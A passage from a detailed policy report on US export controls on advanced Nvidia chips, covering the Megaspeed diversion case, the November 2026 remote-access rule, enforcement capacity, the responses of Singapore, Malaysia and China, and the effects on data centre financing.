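Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary may have kept receiving Nvidia chips. Import records reviewed by Reuters show Nvidia hardware, including H100s, reaching it between 2024 and 2026, according to NDTV's *Months Before Nvidia Row, US Urged Indonesia To Raid Megaspeed Unit* (2026). Some of the hardware came from a subsidiary of the server maker Gigabyte, which suggests that a company can obtain Nvidia chips without buying from Nvidia. Chris McGuire, a China technology expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, asked whether Nvidia's ban covered Megaspeed's subsidiaries, which the joint statement does not address.

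In early 2026, Indonesian police searched the subsidiary's premises at the FBI's request and found server racks that seemed never to have been used, but no GPUs. An unnamed Indonesian official alleged that much of Megaspeed's hardware had gone to China, possibly by private jet, according to The Straits Times' *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026). The empty racks are consistent with that allegation, but the chips could also have gone to a data centre in another country.

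The Treasury and Commerce Departments disagreed publicly over whether to put Megaspeed on the Entity List. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said four agencies had favoured listing the company, but "Commerce BIS has the pen", as quoted in *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), an article on the partisan conservative site RedState. If all four agencies sit on the committee that decides listings by majority, a lack of evidence was probably not the main obstacle. Commerce has not explained the delay.

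US policy towards China may have contributed to the difficulty. Khaleej Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025. The US government had also held off listing more than 100 other companies that officials had flagged as security risks, to avoid raising tensions with China.

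On 12 November 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over his relationship with Alice Huang, who had by then left Megaspeed. The resignation drew attention to the stalled case, and BIS released the remote access rule four days later. The scandal probably affected the rule's timing more than its content, since National Law Review called it "long-awaited".

BIS added Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List on 23 November, eleven days after the resignation. One of them, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is an Alibaba-owned Singapore company that had a financial arrangement with a Megaspeed subsidiary. The listing reflects an official judgment that the companies acted against US interests, but Mint's *Megaspeed blacklisted by US over alleged Nvidia chip diversion to China* notes that nobody has established the alleged diversion. The joint statement announced no charges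 against Megaspeed. The company calls itself a "legitimate and lawful business" and has hired an American law firm to count its GPUs and review its compliance.

Singapore is still investigating Megaspeed and six people. Its authorities concluded they had too little evidence to establish that Alice Huang had committed an offence over the declarations, citing the limited information they had received from the United States and other countries. But police gave her a stern warning for playing down her role in the company and barred her from returning to Singapore.

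Megaspeed documents seen by Reuters show that some of the company's largest transactions involved Apex. But according to HeadTopics' *China-Schmuggel-Firma hat von Nvidia Chips gekriegt*, a German summary, they do not show who used the computing power, whether Chinese companies had remote access, or whether any hardware went to China. An investigator could therefore have a supplier's business papers and still not know who its customers were.

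### Singapore's server fraud cases

Singapore has had more success with a different set of companies, because its prosecutors do not have to trace the chips to their final user. The three men charged in early 2025 were among nine people police and customs officers had arrested that February. Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025) reports that the inquiry began with an anonymous tip-off, not a foreign request.

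The defendants are accused mainly of lying to American server makers. CNA's *2 men charged with fraud over alleged movement of Nvidia chips* reports that prosecutors say two of the men falsely told Dell and Super Micro in 2024 that the servers would go only to the authorised end users. The Standard's *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud* reports that a fourth defendant is charged with conspiring to mislead Dell into believing that Aperia International, a Singapore company, would be the end user.

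Prosecutors charged four companies in July 2026. On 13 November, they charged Shi Bingzhe, the fifth person to be charged in the case. Two companies connected to Shi had bought 917 servers from Aperia in 41 transactions, for more than $100 million, according to Fakti's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore*. Both companies also face charges, bringing the total to five people and six companies. The authorities say the servers may have contained Nvidia chips, but they do not say that all of them did. Shi and the two companies are due back in court on 4 January 2027.

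A fraud case of this kind depends on a written statement, and the supplier has a copy. The November rule could produce similar evidence about rentals, because suppliers must now keep records of the operator's customer checks. An operator that lied about its customers would leave a false document, but someone would still have to discover the lie.

### How many people can look?

BIS's enforcement unit had $87 million in the 2025 fiscal year, according to *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* by Peters (2026), who heads the unit. BIS as a whole had 12 export control officers abroad in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). Funding has since risen, and in *FY27 BIS Budget* the head of BIS, Kessler (2026), asked Congress for a much larger increase. The table uses his figures, except for the total for the whole bureau, which comes from Mondaq's *BIS seeks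 significant funding increase for FY 2027*.

| | Fiscal year 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement posts | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 25 | 65 |
| Budget of the whole bureau | $235 million | $450 million |

*The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge*, an undated article from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, says that a single officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. The article may predate the latest increase in overseas staff.

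These officers carry out end-use checks, which are visits to a foreign buyer to confirm who it is and what it has done with the goods. According to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*, BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, all but 54 of them after the goods had shipped. Officers based abroad did about 88 per cent of the checks, which covered every kind of controlled product. If there were 12 officers all year, each averaged about 135 checks, or more than one every two working days.

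A visit at that pace is long enough to compare serial numbers with an invoice, but finding out who uses the servers would mean going through leases, usage logs and ownership papers, and probably coming back with questions. If a buyer refuses a check, BIS can put it on the Unverified List, which makes supplying it harder, according to Diaz Trade Law's *BIS End-Use Checks*. If a foreign government blocks the check for another 60 days, BIS starts the process of adding the buyer to the Entity List.

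The odds of detection also affect how well fines deter. Peters says the maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher, and considers this too low. For an operator whose profit on an unlawful lease was 20 per cent of the rent, a fine of twice the rent would outweigh the profit on average only if BIS caught more than one such operator in ten.

### What would make detection easier?

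In practice, operators that want more American chips already have to check their customers, and they have the best information for doing so. But they also earn rent from those customers, which gives them a reason not to look too closely. Nvidia's review of Megaspeed shows that a check can also find nothing wrong and still leave reasonable doubts about who owns the customer.

Regular reports from operators would save BIS from having to ask. BIS's published summary of the November rule describes no general duty to report who rents computing power, apart from the reports on American-headquartered recipients. An operator could report each large customer's name, owners and chip count without revealing any of the customer's data.

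The reporting threshold is hard to set. Some experts Tang and Tran consulted said it might have to be ten times lower if a customer could split a sensitive job across about ten clusters. Lowering the November rule's threshold that much would mean reporting every customer with about 76 H100s or more, including many universities and start-ups. Linking separate accounts would also require operators to monitor lawful customers more closely.

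Audits can test whether those reports are true. Nvidia has asked Dell and Super Micro to check that customers in Southeast Asia still have their servers, according to Fortune. An auditor who examined leases and billing records as well as hardware could identify many direct tenants. Rehman (2026) argues in a blog post, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, that inspections must be random or at short notice, since a company with time to prepare can move the evidence. That seems right for servers, but a year of invoices and bank statements is harder to falsify.

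Paying informants may suit rentals especially well, because an operator's sales and technical staff often know who the tenant is. The Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act in May 2026 and sent it to the House. The bill would give informants 10 to 30 per cent of any fines that resulted from their information, and would require BIS to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. But a foreign operator might never pay a fine, and putting it on the Entity List raises no money, so an engineer in Johor could risk their job by reporting a tenant and receive no reward.

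Location verification has received the most attention. In one version, a computer at a known place sends a chip a message and times the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. Tang and Tran report that early versions were accurate to within a few hundred miles. That accuracy is enough to distinguish Johor from Shenzhen, but not from Singapore or Batam. A former BIS agent quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Larger BIS budget would mean more outreach, enforcement* (2025) expected many false alarms and preferred paperwork and end-use checks.

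The Chip Security Act would require advanced AI chips sent abroad to have a security mechanism for detecting diversion. A House committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026. That version did not make location tracking or remote shutdown compulsory, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The bill text Rehman quotes would allow on-site audits to count as the mechanism instead, and would give the Commerce Department a year to impose the requirement.

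The bill was not law in early December 2026, but it had become more likely to pass. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last congressional leader whose approval it needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. The same package includes separate provisions on remote access.

The industry's technical objections have also weakened. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called chip tracking "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff privately told him they could track chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 30 November, Nvidia announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its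 Fleet Intelligence software, which can report chips' locations for US government audits.

Location verification would help against smuggling, and might have resolved much of the uncertainty about Megaspeed's hardware, but it would do far less about rentals. If ByteDance rents a cluster in Johor, the check will correctly show that every chip is in Johor, whether or not the operator has a licence. The version of the bill approved in March also calls for reports when a chip's end user changes, but that would cover a new tenant only if regulators treated the tenant as the end user.

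### Are the largest clusters easier to find?

Some of Tang and Tran's experts were more optimistic, because the most advanced models need large, expensive clusters and officials could therefore concentrate on a small number of sites. A planned campus in Batam, for example, would use 360 megawatts and receive up to 170,000 GPUs in 2027 and 2028, according to News' *Indonesia raided Megaspeed subsidiary before Nvidia fiasco* (2026). A campus that size needs a power connection, construction firms, lenders and a very large order with a server maker.

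Tenants of such sites also tend to become known. DayOne's description of its main customer pointed fairly clearly to ByteDance. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'* relays a New York Times report on a Malaysian data centre that is due to open in 2027 and that journalists already expect to supply a Chinese technology company. If reporters can learn this before a site opens, BIS should be able to as well, especially now that most suppliers need a licence to send chips to Malaysia.

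Megaspeed is the best argument for caution, since it was the largest Nvidia buyer in the region and investigators still could not publicly account for its chips. But it bought most of them when BIS had no licence application where it could ask about tenants. Much of the later delay also seems to have come from deciding whether to list the company, and better detection would not have changed that.

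The optimistic argument is therefore fairly strong for clusters of tens of thousands of chips but weak near the rule's threshold of 758 H100s. That many chips fit in 95 servers and need roughly one megawatt, less than a third of one per cent of the Batam campus's planned power. An operator could have one restricted tenant of that size among hundreds of lawful ones, and BIS would probably not find out unless an employee reported it.

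## Would Singapore, Malaysia and China cooperate or resist?

Singapore and Malaysia have both promised to help Washington, but neither appears to have made it an offence to rent out computing power in breach of the November 2026 rule. Singapore prosecutes companies that lie to get around foreign export controls, and Malaysia requires a permit to send American AI chips out of the country. China has threatened countermeasures and has laws that could make a data centre operator liable for dropping a Chinese tenant, but by early December 2026 it did not appear to have used those laws against the rule. An operator that needs Nvidia chips and dollar loans would therefore probably obey Washington, unless Chinese tenants or owners dominate its business.

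### What Singapore's law covers

Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act of 2002 requires companies to get a permit before they export or tranship goods on an official list, carry them through the country, or send listed technology abroad electronically. They also need a permit for anything likely to be used in weapons of mass destruction, according to the Leader of the Opposition's *Measures to prevent unauthorised arms sales and transfers* (2023). Companies and individuals who break the act risk fines, and individuals also risk prison.

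Singapore's list follows four international arrangements on arms, missiles, and chemical, biological and nuclear technology, whose members agree on what to control. The United States wrote its controls on advanced AI chips by itself. A BIS control on an Nvidia server therefore does not automatically put it on Singapore's list. The server would still need a Singaporean permit if it met one of the list's technical specifications. A rental probably falls outside the act, because the tenant receives computing time rather than a listed item.

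In February 2025, Tan See Leng, then Singapore's second minister for trade and industry, told Parliament that the country had no legal obligation to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. He expected companies to "take into account" those that applied to them, according to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore’s approach to export controls* (2025). The foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, added that any of 200 countries could issue such controls, and that he wanted to say the same thing in Beijing and Washington. He placed the responsibility on the company, according to the ministry's *Transcript of Second Minister for Trade and Industry Dr Tan See Leng* (2025).

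The government has described this expectation in different ways. Later in the same debate, Tan said it expected companies to "abide by" foreign controls. In November 2026 Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that businesses must comply with the relevant controls, according to The Business Times' *Singapore can manage impact of US chip curbs on transhipments*. Both statements go further than expecting companies to take the controls into account, but neither creates an offence. Singapore Customs' April 2025 advisory, *Export Controls on Advanced Semiconductor and Artificial Intelligence (AI) Technologies*, only "encouraged" businesses to check customers, screen end users and watch for warning signs such as odd shipping routes.

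Singapore's criminal law applies when a company is dishonest. An operator that tells Dell its servers will serve local hospitals, but plans to rent them to a company in Beijing, may be committing fraud in Singapore. If an operator bought its servers honestly in 2024 and openly keeps a large Beijing tenant after the 90 days run out, it would break the US rule, but it is hard to see which Singaporean law it would break.

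### How Singapore answered the November rule

On 17 November 2026, two Singaporean ministries said they were studying the rule, talking to affected companies and exploring "trusted access" to chips for Singaporean firms, according to The Business Times' *Singapore to ‘carefully’ study new US advanced semiconductor export controls*. The Straits Times' *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* reports that Wong offered the same day to facilitate US checks on companies in Singapore and said the government knew exactly how data centres there were deploying their advanced chips.

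The November rule concerns who uses the chips over a network, and Wong did not say that the government tracks this too. Jacob Helberg, a senior US State Department official, addressed this issue on 1 December when he said that a chip's location "answers only half the question". He still praised Singapore's cooperation and said Washington wanted the country to shape the standard for trusted AI data centres, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres*.

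On 24 November, Wong said Singapore and the US were working on information sharing and on "a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement", as quoted in The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*. Under such an arrangement, BIS officers could inspect a data centre with Singapore's help, but Singapore would not itself apply US law. Singapore says it treats all its trading partners alike, so if it enforced US chip controls, Beijing could ask it to enforce Chinese controls on rare earths too. Singapore already offers companies the same seminars, advice and grants whether they face US or Chinese restrictions, according to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Written reply to PQ on support measures for Singapore-based firms* (2026).

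Singapore may go further. Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong said on 27 November that it was reviewing how to strengthen its regulation and monitoring of the chip trade, according to CNA's *No confirmation that Nvidia has halted chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. He did not say whether the review covered rentals.

Singapore has also had difficulty getting cooperation from the US. It asked US authorities for help with its own investigation of Megaspeed, but Wong said it did not receive all the information it wanted. Josephine Teo, the digital development minister, said Singapore had been investigating for about four months before it learned that BIS was interested in the same company. CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions* reports that she declined to speculate about the Americans' reasons.

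Singapore has strong reasons to help. Tan said in 2025 that most local demand for advanced chips came from US-headquartered cloud companies, and about 6,000 American companies operate there. Those cloud companies are exempt from the new shipment licence, so the main burden falls on local and other foreign operators. The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* calls this a "two-tier operating environment". Singapore therefore loses less than it first appears to, but its own data centre companies have a fair complaint.

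In *Forget tariffs. New US chip rules are the bigger concern*, the Singaporean analyst Kevin Chen warns that relations could suffer badly if an operator ignored the 90-day deadline and Washington found out. He wants Singapore to propose reforms without waiting for the US to ask, and to identify the rest of Megaspeed's network.

### Malaysia's permits and its planned data centre law

Malaysia began with fewer controls and has changed its position more. In March 2025 its trade minister said that Washington wanted it to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country, according to Lim (2025), in *Malaysia is reportedly tracking the flow of Nvidia chips*. In June, when the press reported on the engineers with suitcases of hard drives, Nvidia servers were still not controlled items under Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act of 2010. The government's data centre task force worked mainly on helping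 the industry grow and had no specific mandate on export controls, according to The Diplomat's *Can Malaysia Avoid Becoming a Loophole in the Global AI Ecosystem?*

On 14 July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry announced that anyone exporting, transhipping or carrying American high-performance AI chips through the country would need a permit and would have to notify the authorities at least 30 days ahead. (The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) dates the requirement to July 2026, apparently by mistake.) The permit requirement gives Malaysia its own legal grounds to stop a shipment of servers from leaving Johor, but it does not cover the rental of servers that stay there.

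Malaysia also promised, in a trade agreement signed in October 2025, to cooperate with the US on export controls and to keep Malaysian companies from undermining US controls. But the agreement had apparently not entered into force by February 2026, when the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs it was meant to reduce. The agreement's status has been doubtful since, so it is unsafe to assume the promise is binding.

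Ministers' statements in November 2026 are better evidence of Malaysia's present policy. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that data centre operators should comply with the US restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). A week later the second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said "We will comply". The government also pledged to tell operators not to host, lease space to or provide services to the Malaysian companies that BIS had just put on the Entity List, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. The pledge goes beyond the US listing, which does not clearly prohibit selling the companies computing time or floor space.

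Malaysia's officials have much less information than they would need to keep these promises. Johari's ministry did not yet have details of operators' customers in China. Royce Tan, an analyst at the Malaysian firm MBSB Research, found this understandable, because operators had never had to disclose their customers and most had signed confidentiality agreements with them. Companies that only rent out space in their buildings may not know who uses the servers.

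The government plans to require disclosure by law. Johari said on 12 November that data centres would have to report their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import. He later said the import reporting would cover only GPUs under US export control, and that the ministry would also collect customer information under the new requirements. The Digital Ministry expects to put its data centre bill before Parliament in 2027, if the government approves it. The first US deadline for existing operators, around 17 February 2027, could well come before the bill becomes law.

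Johari had promised to notify 117 approved data centre projects once Washington officially communicated its requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). After the rule took effect, the ministry was still seeking clarification and had sent no official notice. Operators who wait for one are using up their 90 days, because the US rule applies whether or not Malaysia notifies them.

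### China's laws against complying with foreign restrictions

On 17 November 2026, the day after BIS released the rule, China's Commerce Ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The Foreign Ministry called the rule "long-arm jurisdiction", its usual phrase for applying US law to foreigners (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). But the Commerce Ministry also asked for talks (Stanciuc, *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs*, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi were due to meet two days later, so the statement looks more like a bargaining position than a decision to retaliate.

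If China does act, the Commerce Ministry's blocking rules of January 2021 fit the case closely. They concern foreign laws that wrongly stop Chinese companies from doing normal business with a third country, which is how Beijing would describe a US rule that stops ByteDance from renting a cluster in Singapore. The procedure has several steps:

1. A Chinese company that meets such a restriction must report it to the ministry within 30 days.
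2. The ministry assesses the foreign law and may order people not to comply with it.
3. A company that needs to comply can apply for an exemption.
4. If someone without an exemption complies anyway and harms a Chinese company, that company can sue for compensation in a Chinese court.

The ministry can fine Chinese companies that disobey, including the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign groups. Its power to fine a Singaporean company with no business in China is much less clear.

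The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of June 2021 carries heavier penalties. The government can list foreigners who help to make or carry out "discriminatory restrictive measures" against Chinese companies. It can then freeze their property in China, refuse them visas and forbid Chinese companies to deal with them. The law also bars everyone from carrying out such measures and lets an injured Chinese company sue, apparently without a ministry order. A tenant could therefore already try to sue an operator. The tenant would have to persuade a Chinese court that a US export control counts as a discriminatory measure and that ending a lease amounts to carrying it out.

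China's newest rules, on unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction, took effect in April 2026. The government has invoked them at least twice, both times against the European Union. In May it objected to how the EU was investigating Nuctech, which makes security scanners. In August it did the same for JD.com, an online retailer whose $2.5 billion bid for the German electronics chain Ceconomy had prompted an EU inquiry into possible Chinese subsidies. The Justice Ministry decided that EU demands for information held in China were unlawful and barred all organisations and individuals from complying, according to Global Times' *China counters EU extraterritorial overreach in JD.com probe* (2026).

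The JD.com order is relevant because the November rule's ownership checks also depend on information from China. If Beijing made a similar finding about the US rule, a Chinese tenant might be unable to answer an operator's questions lawfully, and without those answers the supplier could not safely ship the operator more chips. Beijing could obstruct the checks this way, but Chinese companies would probably lose their remaining access to rented chips.

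China has punished a company for following US law before. In February 2025 the Commerce Ministry put PVH, the American owner of Calvin Klein, on its list of "unreliable entities" after investigating it for avoiding cotton from Xinjiang, which US law keeps out of the American market. The listing seriously threatened PVH because it had shops and suppliers in China. Many data centre operators in Southeast Asia have much less to lose in China.

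### Have countermeasures followed?

China does not appear to have announced any measure in response to the rule, or formally found it unlawful, by early December 2026. This is only weak evidence of restraint, because less than three weeks had passed and existing leases could continue until February. Beijing could reasonably wait to see how BIS decides the first licence applications.

Rare earths would give China a way to retaliate against the United States without involving operators in Singapore. China refines most of the world's supply of these metals, which go into magnets for cars, weapons and machinery. In October 2025 it announced controls on foreign-made goods in which Chinese rare earths make up as little as 0.1 per cent of the value, with case-by-case review for some uses in advanced chips. China objects when BIS claims the same kind of authority over Taiwanese goods. China suspended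 its controls in November 2025 under the trade truce, which is still in force, so they are presumably still suspended.

The truce shows how effective this threat can be. BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule, a major export control, about a month after China announced the rare-earth controls. Washington had several reasons to want a truce, but China has never won a comparable concession with its blocking rules. Leah Fahy, an economist at Capital Economics quoted by The Straits Times, says China could respond to the November rule with tighter mineral controls. She thinks they would all but end the truce, so Beijing also has a reason to hold back.

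### A Singaporean operator's choice

Suppose a Singaporean operator owns 10,000 H100s. A company in Beijing leases 4,000 of them, more than five times the November rule's threshold, and has two years left on its contract. Singaporean tenants lease the rest. The operator borrowed dollars to buy the chips and hopes to buy newer ones next year. BIS claims that some past rentals were already unlawful, but that claim covers only tenants using more than half of a site, and the Beijing company uses 40 per cent.

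| What the operator does by mid-February 2027 | Position under US rules | Position towards the tenant and China |
|---|---|---|
| Obtains a licence | Lawful, if it keeps to the conditions | The tenant must disclose who owns it; otherwise little conflict |
| Cuts the tenant to 757 H100s | Needs no licence | The tenant may claim damages for the other 3,243 chips |
| Ends the lease | Needs no licence | The tenant may claim damages for the whole lease |
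| Carries on without a licence | May lose access to new chips, and perhaps face fines | The tenant has no complaint |

Applying for a licence is the obvious first step, but the operator cannot control the result or how long BIS takes, so it would be wise to plan for a refusal.

Cutting the tenant to 757 chips would leave about 68 per cent of the cluster rented, below the roughly 80 per cent needed under Natixis's cost model for newer chips. On those figures, the operator would have to find other tenants for roughly 1,250 chips to keep paying its lender. Not cutting the tenant back could also cause trouble with the lender, because loan agreements often require the borrower to obey sanctions and export laws and let the bank demand early repayment if it does not.

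The tenant's contract claim may be a more immediate problem for the operator than Chinese law. Many commercial contracts excuse a party from doing what export controls forbid, and such a clause would probably protect the operator. Without one, the operator would be in a weaker position. Singapore's courts may refuse to enforce a contract that is illegal where it has to be performed, but this operator performs in Singapore, where the lease is lawful.

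Singapore's courts also expect a company to prove that foreign sanctions apply. In *Kuvera Resources v JPMorgan Chase* (2023), the bank had refused to pay for a coal shipment because its internal records linked the ship to Syria. The bank lost in the Court of Appeal because it had not proved that the ship was Syrian-owned. An operator that drops a tenant only on suspicion of Chinese ownership could lose for the same reason, even though the US rule treats a high probability as knowledge.

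An operator's liability in China depends on what Beijing does and what the operator owns there, because a Chinese judgment is easiest to enforce against property in China. An operator whose buildings, staff and bank accounts are all in Singapore could probably accept that risk, but it could not easily replace Nvidia or its lender. But both Chinese countermeasures and obeying the US rule could badly hurt DayOne, which began as the international arm of the Shanghai data centre company GDS and gets most of its revenue from one customer, probably ByteDance.

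### Washington's leverage and its limits

Washington's strongest leverage is over companies and countries that want more American chips. Data centre and cloud projects made up 35 per cent of the 350.4 billion ringgit of investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. The Malaysian bank CIMB estimates that the US restrictions would take 0.19 percentage points off Malaysia's economic growth in 2027 in its worst case, which assumes six months of disruption and the postponement of a quarter of current construction. Malaysia could bear that loss, since its economy is growing at about 5 per cent.

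The same investment also gives Malaysia a reason to protect Chinese demand. Amir says Western companies dominate large-scale cloud computing in Malaysia, but Natixis links more than 45 per cent of the country's data centre capacity to Chinese owners or tenants. If both are right, Malaysia could not easily do without either group. It would probably choose the Americans if it had to, because Chinese tenants come to Johor largely for Nvidia chips. But it has good reason to delay, ask for clarification and leave the difficult decisions to BIS, which is roughly what it has done so far.

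Singapore also wants good relations with both sides. It will chair ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, in 2027, and ASEAN and China have agreed to make that a year of cooperation on AI, according to CNA's *Singapore prepared to facilitate US checks on how advanced chips are deployed*. Letting American officials do their own checks helps Washington without much harm to Singapore's relations with Beijing.

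US policy towards China makes it harder for Washington to persuade these governments. Since January 2026 BIS has been willing to license sales of H200s to customers in China, so a Malaysian minister can fairly ask why a data centre in Johor should turn away a Chinese company that wants to rent the same chip. Washington can answer that licensing lets BIS find out who the customer is and set conditions. That is a good reason to make the Johor operator apply for a licence, but not to refuse the application. Chen Hong, an academic in Shanghai quoted by Global Times, similarly complains that the exemption for American companies is evidence that commercial interests also shape the policy. BIS can reply that American companies are easier to supervise and still need a licence for large Chinese tenants abroad.

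Foreign governments also have reason to doubt that Washington will keep the rule unchanged. President Trump publicly called for Jensen Huang, a prominent critic of chip controls, to return to Nvidia, and the company reinstated him on 23 November. But a senior White House official reportedly said that export controls were not up for negotiation at that month's summit, and Fahy thinks the administration is moving closer to Congress's tougher position. The truce expires on 10 January 2027, more than five weeks before existing operators need their licences, so if Washington trades the rule away, operators may find out before they have to give up a tenant.

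## What has the new rule changed so far, and where could Chinese demand go instead?

Between 19 November and early December 2026, the new rule delayed new data centre projects in Southeast Asia much more than it disrupted existing rentals. Nvidia reportedly stopped server shipments to four countries, and lenders delayed or began reviewing four loans worth about $7.8 billion. BIS does not appear to have penalised anyone under the rule. Chinese companies have only partial substitutes for the roughly one million H100-equivalents they rent abroad. They can rent in the United States, but Congress may soon end that. They could also buy H200s, which need US licences, use Chinese chips, which are slower and scarce, or smuggle chips, which is a crime.

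### Shares, shipments and loans

Data centre shares fell on 17 November, the day after BIS released the rule. Shares in MN Holdings and Critical Holdings, two Malaysian infrastructure firms, each fell nearly 20 per cent, and those in YTL Power, which works with Nvidia, fell nearly 10 per cent (Latiff and Kok, *US AI chip curbs threaten Southeast Asia data centre boom, shares slump*). Singapore's data centre property trusts fell 2.2 per cent or less (The Straits Times, *Data centre REITs, related stocks slide as US imposes new rule*).

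Nvidia's chief executive had resigned five days earlier, so the rule may not explain the whole fall. A second fall is easier to interpret. YTL Power dropped another 10.4 per cent on 26 November after news of the shipment halt, while the main Malaysian index rose by more than 1 per cent, according to The Rakyat Post's *No Permit, No Chips* (2026).

Dell and Supermicro told buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia that Nvidia would not allow their orders to ship, according to three unnamed people cited by the Financial Times (the article also ran on CNA as *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*). It was unclear whether the halt was temporary, and Nvidia declined to comment.

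Much of this may be ordinary compliance, since a shipment to a non-American buyer in those countries now needs a licence. Nvidia would be going further than the rule requires only if it were also holding back exempt goods, such as servers for American-owned buyers or servers already in transit on 19 November. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) gives 21 December as the last day for completing those shipments. A cloud executive complained to the Financial Times that nobody knew how to apply for a licence. BIS published guidance on 1 December, according to Lin, so some of the confusion may since have cleared.

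Bloomberg's account of the four loans, carried in NDTV's *Billions In Data Centre Deals Grind To Halt After Chip Curbs*, relies on people familiar with the talks.

| Borrower | Loan | Chinese customer | What lenders have reportedly done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centres | $6.6 billion | ByteDance | Some have delayed while they make more checks |
| Aolani Cloud | $480 million | ByteDance | Several are reassessing the loan |
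| Digital Halo | $372 million | Alibaba | One bank has declined and others are asking questions |
| GMI Cloud | $300 million | Tencent | At least one fund has declined |

The $7.8 billion total is the size of the loans, not the amount lenders have withdrawn, and Bridge accounts for 85 per cent of it. No deal had been reported cancelled by 29 November, according to *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026). The research firm SemiAnalysis puts delayed or cancelled AI cloud business at $12.58 billion, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That figure may include some of the same projects, so adding the two could count those projects twice.

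The Financial Times separately reported that bankers had stopped issuing about $500 million of credit for Aolani, almost certainly the $480 million loan in the table. It said the bankers had already agreed to lend, whereas The Straits Times' *Banks pause US$480 million chip loan tied to China’s ByteDance* said five lenders were still evaluating the deal. Some bankers privately called the loan dead. Aolani said it was working with regulators and lenders to complete the project in compliance with the rule, but the Financial Times reported that ByteDance might drop it.

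### Why lenders pulled back before any penalty

A bank can lose money on a data centre loan even if BIS never accuses it of anything. The borrower repays the loan from rent, which it can lose if BIS refuses a licence. Dechert points out that the collateral may lose value too. If the bank seizes the chips, selling them to another Malaysian operator now requires a US licence unless the buyer is American-owned.

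Suppose a bank lends $100 million for chips and earns $3 million a year, or 3 per cent, after its own borrowing costs. If it sees a one-in-ten chance that BIS will refuse the licence and the bank will lose half the loan, its expected loss is $5 million, more than a year and a half of profit, before counting any legal risk to the bank.

A lender that waits, by contrast, loses only a few months of interest. By mid-February it may have seen BIS's first licensing decisions, and it will know whether the trade truce with China continued past its expiry date of 10 January. Citigroup and JPMorgan have reportedly tried to protect themselves by adding a clause to the Bridge loan that makes the borrower responsible for complying with export controls. According to Faisal, a breach could let the lenders declare a default.

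The pause is good evidence that banks take the rule seriously, but weak evidence of whether BIS can enforce it for years. Companies with the most to lose in the United States usually withdraw first, as large Chinese banks did when Washington threatened them over Russia. Others may replace them. Chinese banks have provided 12 per cent of syndicated loans for data centres in Southeast Asia since 2023, according to *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026). Fifteen of them pledged $18.9 billion, or 64 per cent, of a loan to ByteDance that was reportedly for data centres in the region.

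The shipment halt is harder to get around than the credit freeze because Chinese lenders can replace Citigroup's money but not Nvidia's servers. But the halt affects only new chips. To enforce the rule on chips already installed, BIS has to know who is renting them, and Malaysia's government cannot yet provide that information. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," the trade minister told Parliament on 1 December, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*.

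Better evidence will come after 17 February 2027, when existing providers need their licences. Garcia Herrero suggests watching cancelled leases, licence approvals for Chinese tenants, chip rental prices and Malaysia's server imports. Share prices are a weaker guide because they reflect expected profits rather than how much computing power Chinese companies have lost.

### Renting or building in the United States

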